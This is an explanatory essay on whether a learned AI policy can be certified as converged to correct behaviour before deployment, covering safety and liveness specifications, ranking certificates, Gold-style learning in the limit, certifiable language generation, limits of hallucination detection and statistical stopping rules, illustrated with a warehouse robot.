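# Certifying that a learned AI policy has converged to correct behaviour before deployment

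## What certifying a learned policy would involve

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Engineers write some policies by hand, but many systems now learn theirs through training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the system's behaviour scores well on examples or in trials. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning most concerned with policies, the score comes from a reward signal that the system receives as it acts. A learned policy is spread over thousands or billions of parameters, so nobody can approve it by reading it, as they might a page of instructions. Certifying it means producing evidence, before deployment, that it is correct and will remain so.

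A warehouse robot, for example, observes camera images, its position on a floor plan and whether it is carrying a parcel, and it acts by setting the speed of its wheels. Its owner wants it to stop for people and eventually deliver its parcel. During training, the robot gains reward for each delivery and loses reward for each near miss. After many attempts, it delivers most parcels and stops for most people. Similarly, a language model that operates software observes the text so far and acts by producing the next words or commands.

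Researchers usually let a policy involve chance. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function from the agent's internal state to a probability distribution over actions. A robot in the same aisle may therefore turn left nine times and right the tenth.

A specification states correct behaviour precisely enough to check. "Stop for people" is too vague, but it could be specified as a requirement that whenever a person comes within two metres, the wheels stop within half a second and stay still until the person has moved away. The delivery duty might become a requirement that after every pick-up, the robot eventually sets the parcel down at the address on its label.

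A certificate is finite evidence that supports a stated claim about a policy and that a person or machine can verify. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares it to a receipt. Checking a certificate always finishes, but searching for one may not. Some certificates can be easy to get. For example, a log that records the wheels turning beside a person at 10:42 on Tuesday certifies that the robot broke its specification. The owner, however, wants a certificate that the robot will never break its specification.

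### Three questions in one word

Engineers commonly ask whether a system in training has converged. That question combines three others, which are whether the policy has stopped changing, whether the policy it settled on is correct, and whether it will stay correct in use. The robot's policy can stop changing without being correct, and it can be correct when training ends without staying correct in use.

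Checking whether a policy has stopped changing involves looking at both its behaviour and its performance. Abel and colleagues distinguish convergence of behaviour (what the agent does) from convergence of performance (how well it scores), and experiments show that behaviour can keep changing after performance has levelled off. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) examined DQN, a method in which a neural network estimates the value of each available action and the system takes the one with the highest estimate. On Atari video games, a single update of the parameters changed the preferred action in about 10% of game situations. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates that much change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores were no longer changing, each update still changed the preferred action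 in about 5% of situations.

A flat score curve is therefore poor evidence that a policy has settled. Near ties between actions seem to be part of the reason. When Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up, the churn fell substantially. For the robot, a near tie could be two aisles of equal length. Switching between them doesn't lower the score, and it is harmless unless people eat lunch in one of them.

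Many published results lack even the flat curve. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no demonstration of convergence in 28 of 66 papers and only a partial one in another 19. It calls determining convergence an open problem and recommends that researchers show their metrics stabilising before they end training. That would be an improvement, though given the Atari results, a stable metric is better evidence of performance than of behaviour.

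Even if the robot's policy has stopped changing, it may have settled on the wrong behaviour. If the trainers set the penalty for near misses too high, the robot can score best by never leaving its charging station, so it stays there. Or, if nobody crouched during training, it may stop for people who are standing but drive on towards people crouching at the low shelves. More training in the same building, with the same penalties and staff who never crouch, would not correct either fault.

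A correct policy can go wrong later if its surroundings change. For example, the warehouse might add a night shift, and the cameras might miss dark clothing in dim light. The policy can also go wrong if the robot keeps learning after release. Freezing the policy's parameters prevents errors from further learning, but not those caused by changed surroundings. Most certificates assume a frozen policy. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) derives stability certificates for learned policies, but requires the policy to be fixed and leaves stability during updates to further analysis.

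A policy's behaviour can still change after its parameters are frozen. Abel and colleagues define an agent's state to include its memory as well as its parameters. For example, a robot with frozen parameters that remembers yesterday's blocked aisle will take a different route today. Certification therefore has to cover the robot's behaviour with every memory it might accumulate.

Some of the checking can happen after release. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends certifying a learned policy before deployment, then tracking the certified quantity from episode to episode and halting the system if that quantity rises above a set tolerance. Such a rise can be a sign of distribution shift, a difference between the situations the developers tested and those the system meets in use. This monitoring is sensible, but it detects problems only once the robot is already among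 people, and the owner wanted to know beforehand.

The three questions are also independent in the other direction, since a policy can be correct without having stopped changing. For example, a robot may still alternate between two equally good routes, and every version of it may be correct.

### "Never" and "eventually"

The robot's two duties differ in what evidence would show that the robot had broken them. Lamport (1977) named the two types of requirement in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. "Safety" here has a technical meaning, broader than freedom from harm. A rule that the robot never enters aisle nine is a safety property even if aisle nine is empty.

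Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, distinguishes safety from liveness by where a violation can be seen. If a run of the system violates a safety property, one can point to the place in the run where it does so. Seeing that a run violates a liveness property would require looking at the whole run, which is infinite. For example, a log that ends with the robot still holding its parcel doesn't establish a violation, since delivery might have come a minute later. More precisely, a run satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite beginning of the run satisfies it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so these two kinds cover whatever the owner might require of a single run.

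The same definitions apply to learned systems. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) uses them for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A safety property requires that the system never reach a bad state, and a liveness property requires that it eventually reach a good one.

A specification with only safety properties or only liveness properties is easy to satisfy in a useless way. As Lamport remarks, a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, as does the robot parked at its charging station. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Deliver within thirty minutes" is a safety property because a log that reaches the thirty-first minute without a delivery refutes it. Without a deadline, a delivery in a billion years would satisfy "eventually deliver", and Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in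 theory. He defends it on practical grounds, since proving that a program finishes at all is easier than proving that it finishes by a given time, and a program that never finishes will certainly not finish soon enough.

In some settings, a finite certificate can support a claim that something will eventually happen. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) uses one to show that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate, a ranking supermartingale, assigns each situation a non-negative number called its rank. The checker confirms that from every situation short of the target, the rank falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step.

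Take a corridor of ten cells with the delivery point at the end. At each step the robot moves forward one cell with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 its wheels slip and it stays put. With *d* cells to go, let the rank be V(*d*) = *d*/0.9, which is the expected number of steps remaining. After one step the expected rank is

0.9 × (*d* − 1)/0.9 + 0.1 × *d*/0.9 = *d*/0.9 − 1,

a fall of exactly one. The checker does this sum for each of the ten cells and is finished. A quantity that cannot drop below zero cannot go on falling by one forever, so the robot reaches the end of the corridor with probability 1. (An endless series of slips remains conceivable, but its probability is zero.) A thousand successful trips would not have established as much, because successes on sampled runs cannot exclude a run that fails forever.

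The sums hold for the corridor as described. If one floor tile has a lip that the wheels cannot climb, the real robot stops there for good, and the arithmetic, though correct, does not apply to the real corridor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that carry quantitative guarantees, includes this dependence on the description in its definitions. Its verifier establishes that a system satisfies a safety specification *with respect to a world model*, which is a description of how the system's environment behaves.

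A sound checker never passes an incorrect policy, and a complete checker passes every correct one. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Where people could get hurt, soundness matters more, because a false pass deploys a dangerous robot while a false refusal keeps a good one out of use. Ranking certificates achieve both properties in a finite model with known probabilities, because a certificate exists exactly when the robot reaches the target with probability 1 from every situation. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of checkable certificates can be both sound and complete for programs in general, even for a simple prohibition.

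### How much a guarantee covers

The strongest guarantee holds for every input, so the robot never fails to stop in any situation the world model allows, however rare. That includes a worker crouching behind a pallet, but only if the model contains crouching workers.

A weaker guarantee covers only a share of inputs, so it depends on how common each input is. The deployment distribution is the mix of situations that the policy meets in use. For the robot, this might be mostly empty aisles, with a fair number of walking adults and, on open days, a few children. A guarantee might then state that the robot fails to stop in at most one in 1,000 encounters drawn from this distribution, and that the certification procedure had at most a 5% chance of certifying this falsely. The 5% is the error probability, written δ. It describes the test rather than the robot, so lowering δ with a larger test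 does not make the robot any safer. The permitted failures may also be concentrated in one kind of encounter. If crouching workers make up fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the robot can fail to stop for every one of them without violating the guarantee.

A δ can also apply to a stronger claim. When the learner has to estimate the corridor's unknown slip rate from samples, Akshay and colleagues obtain a valid ranking certificate with probability at least 1 − δ. A valid certificate covers every starting point, and the chance that unlucky samples produced an invalid one is at most δ. Their method assumes a known lower limit on the probability of any event that can happen.

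A measured score is weaker still. If a robot stopped in 998 of 1,000 trials, that result bears on next month's encounters only under assumptions about how the testers chose the trials and how next month will resemble them. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), on learned controllers for industrial processes, proposes writing such terms into a "deployment contract" that specifies the distribution, the tolerated risk, the error level and a fallback policy. Its guarantee limits wrong approvals only on average, across policies that come from a common source and are statistically interchangeable. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer trains fifty robots and submits the one that looks best, because the submitted robot is then not interchangeable with the others.

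### What the specification leaves out

Even the strongest of these guarantees is relative to a specification. The seL4 project maintains a formally verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware. The kernel's proofs are among the most thorough for working software, but the project still warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", and that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

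The robot could satisfy both clauses of its specification and still deliver every parcel crushed or four days late, or correctly stop for a passer-by but block a fire exit. The owner wrote no clause about damage, lateness or blocked exits, so no certificate covers them, and a more rigorous proof of the same two clauses would not help. The owner can add clauses, and a checker can examine each one, but no checker can confirm that the list contains everything the owner cares about.

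Some requirements are also hard to state in a form that can be checked. "A person within two metres" describes the warehouse, but the robot's policy receives only camera pixels, so a proof about the robot needs an account of how people appear to its cameras in every posture and light. The problem is harder for a language model. "Does not mislead the user" is a reasonable requirement, but nobody has a definition of it that a program could apply to every conversation. Until such a system has a specification, "converged to correct behaviour" has no exact meaning for it and cannot be certified.

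### Who does the judging

Two parties might try to establish that a policy meets a given specification. One is an outsider, such as a customer, a test laboratory or a regulator, who receives a frozen policy that does not change during the examination. The outsider can run the policy, may be able to inspect its parameters, and can ask the developer for supporting evidence.

A learner judging its own progress keeps receiving data, and each batch may call for another revision. At some point the learner, or the program that trains it, has to conclude that no further revision is needed. By then the learner may have been right for a long time without any way to tell. Theorists call this learning in the limit.

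## Learners that converge without knowing it

Learning in the limit began as a theory of how anyone could work out the rules of a language from example sentences. E. Mark Gold set it up as a game in his 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold treats a language as a set of sentences, so the game also works for sets of any other things that can be told apart, such as numbers or a robot's permitted moves.

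A teacher and a learner both know a class of possible targets. The teacher secretly picks one and lists its elements one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every element eventually appears. After each element, the learner guesses the target. The learner identifies the class in the limit if, for every target and every such listing, its guesses are all correct from some point on.

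One learner for the class of all finite sets of numbers always guesses the set of numbers it has seen so far. If the target is {3, 8, 20}, its guess becomes right once all three numbers have appeared, and never changes again. The learner cannot tell that this has happened, because a teacher who has repeated 3, 8 and 20 a thousand times could still show 41. Whatever numbers the learner has seen, they also fit another target in the class with one more number. Any announcement of success could therefore be wrong, and Gold's definition doesn't require the learner to make one.

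In related work in logic, Putnam (1965), in *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski*, considered decision procedures that may change their mind any finite number of times. A machine receives a number and prints a finite sequence of yeses and nos, and the last one counts as its answer. Someone who has just read "yes" has the right answer unless the machine is going to print again, and there is no general way to tell whether it will. Allowing this uncertainty lets such machines answer questions that no ordinary procedure can, such as whether a given program ever halts. The machine prints "no", runs the program, and prints "yes" if the program halts. Gold published a paper on limiting recursion in the same issue of the journal.

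Some classes cannot be learned even if the learner never has to announce that it has converged. One example is the class containing every finite set of natural numbers and ℕ, the set of all natural numbers. The teacher shows 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, which it must do eventually because an endless run of 1s is a legitimate presentation of {1}. The teacher then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. Every number appears in the stream, so the target is ℕ, yet the learner guesses a wrong, finite set infinitely often. Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

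Gold also studied a teacher who goes through all possible sentences, here the natural numbers, and labels each as inside or outside the target. With these labels, the same class becomes learnable. The learner guesses ℕ until it sees a number labelled "outside", then guesses the set of numbers labelled "inside" so far.

### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes a learner can identify in the limit from unlabelled examples. Every target *L* in the class must have a tell-tale, which is a finite subset *T* of *L* such that no member of the class both contains *T* and is a proper subset of *L*. This condition is also sufficient if one ignores how to compute the tell-tales.

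Tell-tales protect against guessing too large a set. If the learner's guess lacks some element of the target, that element will eventually appear and expose the mistake. But if the guess contains the whole target and more, every future example will fit it. If a learner waits for the tell-tale of *L* before guessing *L*, the target cannot be a smaller set inside *L*, so if *L* is wrong, an example outside *L* must eventually arrive.

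Suppose the warehouse robot learns which aisles it may use by watching a human driver. The aisles are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, to represent more situations than anyone could go through. The trainers know that exactly one aisle is off-limits, but not which, so the class consists of the sets ℕ∖{*i*}, the natural numbers without *i*, for every *i*. The robot can guess that the forbidden aisle is the lowest-numbered one it has not yet seen in use. If that is aisle 4, the driver eventually uses aisles 1, 2 and 3. From then on the guess is right, because the driver never uses aisle 4. No set in this class is a proper subset of another, so even the empty set serves as a tell-tale.

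Now suppose there might be no forbidden aisle, which adds ℕ to the class. Any finite set *T* misses some number *i*, so ℕ∖{*i*} contains *T* and is a proper subset of ℕ. So ℕ has no tell-tale, and no learner can identify the enlarged class in the limit.

### One guess that must be right

Finite identification is stricter than identification in the limit because the learner can wait as long as it needs but gets only one guess, which must be correct. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this conclusive learning, because the learner knows with certainty that its conjecture is true. It is possible exactly when every target has a *definite* tell-tale, a finite set of observations that fits that target and no other. An ordinary tell-tale rules out only the smaller sets inside the target.

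Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015), in *Learning Actions Models*, apply both standards to an agent that learns what its actions do. In one example, a button may turn a light on, turn it off, flip it or do nothing. After pressing the button once in the dark and once with the light on, the agent knows which kind of button it has. They prove that an agent can finitely identify any deterministic action, meaning one whose result depends only on the starting state, if it can fully observe the results.

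Actions that involve chance are identifiable only in the limit. If a trick coin always lands tails, no number of tosses can rule out that it is an ordinary coin that will land heads later, so the agent can never conclude that the coin has only one outcome. But if the agent knows beforehand that the coin always lands on the same side, it can learn which side from a single toss. Whether a toss is conclusive depends on which possibilities the agent started with.

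Using the result for deterministic actions can also require a very large number of observations, because Bolander and Gierasimczuk's general learner waits until it has observed the action in every possible state. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the surroundings give 2³⁰ states, more than a billion.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly draws a similar distinction for single hypotheses. A method verifies a hypothesis *with certainty* if it eventually gives a final verdict of "true" whenever the hypothesis is true, and never does so when it is false. A method verifies a hypothesis *in the limit* if its answers settle on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. If it is false, the answers may keep changing forever.

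"The robot will hit someone" is verifiable with certainty, because one collision proves it. "The robot will make only finitely many mistakes", meaning that it converges to making none, is verifiable only in the limit. A method can output "true" after each encounter without a mistake and "false" after each mistake. If the robot eventually stops making mistakes, the output stays "true" from then on, but no finite record can prove either that the mistakes have stopped or that more will follow.

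### Certifying what a learner produces

A robot can work without knowing every permitted aisle if it knows enough of them. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan developed a theory of this easier goal, with language models in mind. Their learner, called a generator, sees the same stream of examples as Gold's learner but only has to produce new elements of the target. They proved that a generator can succeed in the limit on every countable class, meaning one whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Both aisle classes are countable, so the result applies to them.

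Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, point out that such a generator never gets confirmation that it has succeeded. People who train real models watch their metrics for a sign that training is complete, and Mansouri and colleagues ask when a sign that guarantees correctness can exist. In their version of the game, the generator answers each new example with an infinite set of elements, which a user could keep drawing from after training ends. It generates in the limit if, from some round on, every set it outputs lies inside the target. It generates *stably* if the set also eventually stops changing.

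*Certifiable* generation adds a certificate *c*, a function that takes the examples seen so far and returns 0 or 1. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Soundness.** Whenever *c* returns 1, the generator's current output lies inside every member of the class that contains all the examples seen so far.
- **Eventual certification.** For every target and every order of examples, *c* returns 1 after finitely many rounds.

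Soundness has to cover every target that still fits the data, because the data don't determine which of them is the true one. Once *c* has returned 1, the generator can freeze its output. Later examples can only rule out targets, so the certified set stays valid. Every certifiably generatable class is therefore also stably generatable.

A validation curve, the usual sign that training is complete, does not meet the soundness condition, because policies that behave differently outside the held-out examples can have the same curve.

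Mansouri and colleagues prove that a class 𝓛 is certifiably generatable if and only if every target *K* in it has a finite subset *T*<sub>*K*</sub> with

| ⋂ { *L* ∈ 𝓛 : *T*<sub>*K*</sub> ⊆ *L* } | = ∞.

In words, the members of the class that contain *T*<sub>*K*</sub> must have infinitely many elements in common. For necessity, let *T*<sub>*K*</sub> be the examples seen by a round at which *c* returns 1. By soundness, the generator's infinite output lies inside every member that contains these examples, so those members share infinitely many elements. For sufficiency, let the generator compute the intersection of all members consistent with the data, and let it output and certify that intersection whenever it is infinite. Since *T*<sub>*K*</sub> is finite, all of it eventually appears, and from then on the intersection is infinite.

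This condition is weaker than finite identification because many targets may remain possible, as long as they overlap enough. In one of the paper's examples, the target is the set of strings that a pattern such as *xyx* can produce. Each variable stands for any string of letters, including the empty one. Suppose the learner sees the word *ab*. Some choice of strings for the variables produced it. Doubling every letter in those strings produces *aabb*, tripling produces *aaabbb*, and so on, so all these words belong to the target whatever the pattern is. A single non-empty word is therefore enough for a certificate, although with a two-letter alphabet no learner can identify these targets even in the limit.

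By contrast, no certificate is possible for the class with exactly one forbidden aisle, because the aisles common to all remaining targets always form a finite set. Let *D* be the finite set of aisles that the robot has seen in use. The targets still possible are the sets ℕ∖{*i*} for every *i* outside *D*. Each aisle outside *D* is missing from one of these targets, so only the aisles in *D* are common to all of them. The robot's guess still converges to the exact target, but even after seeing a million aisles in use, the robot cannot guarantee that any given unseen aisle is permitted.

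### A hierarchy of guarantees

Mansouri and colleagues rank these requirements from strongest to weakest, starting with an older one, uniform generation. Each requirement implies those below it, and at each step down, some class meets the lower requirement but not the higher one.

| Requirement | What the generator achieves | A class that meets this requirement but not the one above |
|---|---|---|
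| Uniform | Correct after a number of examples fixed in advance for the whole class | (top of the order) |
| Certifiable | Reaches a point at which it can prove its output correct | The first *i* even numbers plus an infinite set of odd numbers found in no other target |
| Stable | Settles on one correct set, perhaps without being able to prove it | All the sets ℕ∖{*i*} |
| In the limit | Eventually always correct, but may keep changing its output | All the sets ℕ∖{*i*}, and ℕ itself |

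In the class of even and odd numbers, the odd numbers for *i* = 1 are 1, 5, 9 and so on, and those for *i* = 2 are 3, 11, 19 and so on. No two targets share an odd number, so seeing one identifies the target and allows a certificate. However, a teacher may show all *i* even numbers first, and *i* can be as large as the teacher likes. The learner always reaches a certificate eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will take. Certifiability is therefore enough for a developer who can train until a certificate appears, but a developer who must fix the length of a trial in advance needs uniform generation.

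In the bottom row, a generator can always output ℕ minus the lowest number it has not yet seen. If the target is ℕ∖{4}, the output settles on ℕ∖{4}. If the target is ℕ, the output is correct in every round because it contains only permitted numbers. But it never settles, because the lowest unseen number keeps rising.

Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved that no generator can settle on every target in this class, which contains ℕ and ℕ∖{*i*} for every number *i*. Suppose that a generator given examples from ℕ reaches a point after which no further examples would change its output. (If it never did, a teacher could choose examples that kept the output changing forever.) Its output is infinite, so it contains some number *i* that has not appeared in the examples. The same examples could have come from ℕ∖{*i*}, and on that target the generator would keep outputting a set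 that wrongly contains *i*.

Finite classes always allow uniform generation, so the learner can know in advance when it will have made its last mistake, but that point can come very late. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) considers two possible targets that have exactly *n* elements in common. While the teacher goes through the common elements, the generator can avoid mistakes by producing common elements too. When they run out, it has to pick an element that belongs to only one of the targets, and the teacher can make that pick wrong by choosing the other target. The generator makes one mistake in total, immediately after *n* flawless rounds. Similarly, if two rulebooks agree on a million cases, a million correct answers on those cases give no reason to expect the next answer to be correct.

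For any finite class 𝓛 of targets, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most log₂ |𝓛| mistakes, so at most ten for 1,024 targets. How late the last mistake can come depends on the closure dimension, which is the size of the largest finite overlap among any of the targets. The closure dimension can be arbitrarily large even with only two targets, so an algorithm that makes few mistakes may still make its last one late.

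A cooperative teacher could shorten the wait. With two rulebooks, any case that only one of them permits is enough for a certificate, and Mansouri and colleagues prove that one well-chosen example is enough in every finite class. For each *n*, they also construct an infinite class in which some target needs *n* chosen examples. Only someone who already knows the target can choose these examples well, so nobody may be able to do it if the robot's owner has never written down which aisles are permitted.

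### Letting the learner ask

A learner can also ask questions, as when the robot asks a foreman whether it may use a particular aisle. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju added such membership queries to the generation game. In each round, the learner names one element and is told truthfully whether it belongs to the target. Mansouri and colleagues show that with queries a class is certifiably generatable if and only if every target *K* has two finite sets, *P*<sub>*K*</sub> inside *K* and *N*<sub>*K*</sub> outside it, such that the members of the class that contain all of *P*<sub>*K*</sub> and none of *N*<sub>*K*</sub> have infinitely many elements in common.

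When exactly one aisle is off-limits, the robot can solve the problem with queries. It asks about aisle 1, then aisle 2, and so on until the foreman says no. If he says no to aisle *i*, only ℕ∖{*i*} fits the answer, and the robot can certify every other aisle at once. Here *P*<sub>*K*</sub> is empty and *N*<sub>*K*</sub> is {*i*}.

If it is possible that no aisle is forbidden, the target might be ℕ, and *N*<sub>*K*</sub> must then be empty because nothing lies outside ℕ. For any finite *P*<sub>*K*</sub>, the members of the class that contain it are ℕ itself and every ℕ∖{*i*} with *i* outside *P*<sub>*K*</sub>. These sets have only the finitely many numbers in *P*<sub>*K*</sub> in common, so the condition fails. The robot will find a forbidden aisle if there is one and can then certify the rest, but if there is none, the foreman says yes to every question and the robot can never rule out a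 refusal at the next one.

Queries do help the robot converge. It can treat every aisle as permitted until the foreman refuses one, so it changes its output at most once. No generator settles on every target in this class without queries. Mansouri and colleagues prove more generally that, with queries, every class that is generatable in the limit is also stably generatable.

Even when identification in the limit is easy, queries may not let a learner certify its guess. Another of the paper's classes translates into a standard list of aisles and, for each *j*, a variant in which aisle *j* is closed and detour *j* is open. The learner guesses the standard list until it sees a detour in use, then switches to the matching variant. If the standard list is the target, the learner's first guess is right and never changes, but the learner cannot certify any infinite set of aisles. Finitely many examples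 and answers rule out only finitely many variants, so any infinite set of aisles includes one that is closed in a remaining variant.

### Judging someone else's model

Gold's game also applies to an outsider who examines a finished model. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses it to examine whether a program could detect hallucinations, meaning fluent outputs that are false. Let *K* be the set of true statements and *G* the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if *G* contains a statement outside *K*. The detector sees the true statements one by one and can check whether a given statement is in *G*. In each round it declares whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its verdict is correct from some round on.

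Karbasi and colleagues prove that a countable class of possible truths allows such a detector if and only if the class is identifiable in the limit. If a learner can identify *K*, the detector takes the learner's current guess and searches a growing list of statements for one that the model produces and the guess excludes. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify *K* by running a copy of it on each candidate, as if that candidate were the model's output. The learner rules out a candidate when a true statement appears that the candidate lacks, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains a statement outside *K*. From some round on, the first candidate in the list that passes both tests is *K*.

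Detection from true statements alone is therefore harder than generation, which is possible for every countable class. The paper describes such detection as typically impossible, but that depends on the class. In its introductory example, the possible targets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The paper claims that no detector exists for this class, but its own theorem implies that one does, because a learner can identify the class by guessing the multiples of the smallest number seen so far. When the target is the multiples of *i*, that number eventually equals *i*. This error in the example doesn't affect the theorem.

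The detector can succeed for every countable class if it instead sees every statement labelled true or false. It declares a hallucination once it finds that the model produces a statement labelled false, and until then declares that there is none. A verdict of hallucination is final because the detector can point to the false statement. A verdict of no hallucination always remains open to revision, even when it is correct, so the detector can converge to the right answer without ever being able to certify that the model is free of hallucinations.

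Karbasi and colleagues offer this result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the outputs they prefer. The support is loose because the theorem assumes that every statement eventually gets a correct label, whereas human raters label a tiny sample and make errors.

### How far this applies to real training

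People were arguing about what Gold's theorem implies for real learners long before language models existed. Children seem to learn their first language with little correction, and some theorists concluded that they must be born with a restriction on the languages they consider. Johnson (2004) discusses this argument and notes that people disagree about what exactly the theorem shows. Gold's model of learning also differs in several ways from how a policy is trained in practice. Some of these differences strengthen the case for applying the theorem to trained policies, and others weaken it.

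The positive results are hard to use because they assume a known class. A certificate holds for every target in the class, but it can fail if the real target lies outside. Suppose the robot assumes exactly one aisle is forbidden, hears "no" at aisle 7 and certifies all the others. If aisle 12 is also forbidden, the certificate is false even though the robot followed the procedure. Developers rarely have a list of all the forms that correct behaviour might take, and enlarging the class to be safe makes certificates harder to get, as happened when ℕ was added to the aisle class.

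The results also allow unlimited computation. The generator in Mansouri and colleagues' proof has to compute the intersection of infinitely many sets and determine whether it is infinite. Faster computers therefore will not help where certification is impossible under these terms, and a practical method may not exist even where it is possible. The results also assume that every example is correct, so the data are cleaner than in practice. Mansouri and colleagues leave certification from noisy data as an open problem.

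A policy also has a harder task than a generator, which chooses what to produce and so can stay within the part of the target it can identify with certainty. The robot has to respond to whichever person steps into the aisle, and a certificate that covers infinitely many situations may not cover that encounter. Karbasi and colleagues likewise study models without prompts, and expect their negative results to carry over to models that respond to users.

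The argument with growing finite sets needs a teacher who can choose the worst order of examples by reacting to each guess. But the aisle classes cannot be certified in any order, because every finite sample leaves the same gap. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold when examples arrive at random.

Randomness matters more if the certificate is allowed some chance of being wrong. Soundness here requires the output to be correct for every target that fits the data, with no allowance for rare errors. If the driver's trips are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the robot will probably seldom need an aisle that has not appeared in a million trips. A statistical stopping rule can use such evidence to end training, with some probability δ of stopping wrongly.

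## Stopping rules for reinforcement learning

In Gold's game, the teacher can always hold back the example that would expose a mistake. Most reinforcement learning theory instead assumes that the environment responds to each action at random, with fixed probabilities. If a robot's wheels slip on one step in ten, they keep slipping at that rate, and a few thousand steps give a good estimate of it. The sample may still be unrepresentative, but the learner can calculate the chance that it leads to a wrong conclusion and stop once that chance falls below a chosen δ.

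### Convergence without a date

The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions and fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward, which depend only on the current state and action. Q-learning, a classic learning method, keeps a table with an entry Q(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking *a* in *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the learner takes *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, it replaces the entry with

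(1 − α) × Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × (highest entry for *s*′)].

The step size α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the entry is 4, the step gives no reward and the highest entry for the next state is 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new entry is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 6.5.

In *Q-Learning* (1992), Watkins and Dayan proved that the learner's table of action values converges to the true values with probability 1 if the learner stores each value separately, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. From some point on, the action with the highest value in each state is then a best action.

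The theorem gives no bound on when that point comes. Suppose a shortcut earns the warehouse robot one extra point per trip, but one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision that loses it 20,000 points, so the shortcut loses one point per trip on average. After 5,000 trips, the robot still has a 60% chance of having had no collision, in which case its table favours the shortcut and looks settled. If collisions were a hundred times rarer and lost the robot a hundred times as many points, the table would typically stay wrong for a hundred times as long. The theorem covers both cases and every rarer one, so no fixed number of trips is enough for all of them.

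*Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) gives a number of steps after which the table is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This number grows in proportion to 1/μ<sub>min</sub>, where μ<sub>min</sub> is the share of steps that the learner spends on its least-visited pair of state and action. For example, 1/μ<sub>min</sub> is 4,000 if the robot visits 4,000 pairs equally often, but ten million if it reaches one of them only once in ten million steps. Using this result to decide when to stop training therefore requires knowing μ<sub>min</sub> in advance.

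A learner without that knowledge has to determine from its own data when its policy is correct. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) separates recommending policies from deciding when to stop. The learner produces a sequence of recommended policies, which may converge without anyone recognising it, and a stopping time identifies a moment when the current recommendation is correct with probability greater than 1 − δ.

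### Choosing between two routes

The simplest case, called a two-armed bandit, has one state and two actions. The robot can take route A or route B, and the score for each trip follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on that route's average. The gap is the difference between the two averages.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) describes a strategy as a set of rules for which option to try next, when to stop, and what to recommend. A strategy is δ-PAC (for "probably approximately correct") if it recommends the better option with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the two options have different averages.

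One natural test computes a confidence interval for each option and stops when one interval lies entirely above the others. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) attributes this test to a family of older algorithms. Ordinary textbook intervals are unsuitable because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. A 99% interval has a 1% chance of missing the true average at that sample size, but the chance of at least one miss grows when a learner checks after every trip. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum of *k* independent draws with average 0 and variance 1 repeatedly comes close to √(2*k* ln ln *k*), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √*k*. If the routes are almost equal, a learner that stops at the first "significant" difference will therefore stop because of noise and choose the worse route nearly half the time.

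Herbert Robbins published a rule in 1970 that allows for the repeated checks. In the version that Kaufmann and colleagues give, the learner divides its trips equally between the routes. After *t* trips in total, with an observed difference *D* between the average scores, it stops if

*t* × *D*²/8 > ((*t* + 1)/*t*) × ln((*t* + 1)/(2δ)).

The right-hand side rises slowly with *t*, which keeps the total error probability below δ over all the checks. With a true gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the left-hand side typically exceeds the right after about 10,500 trips.

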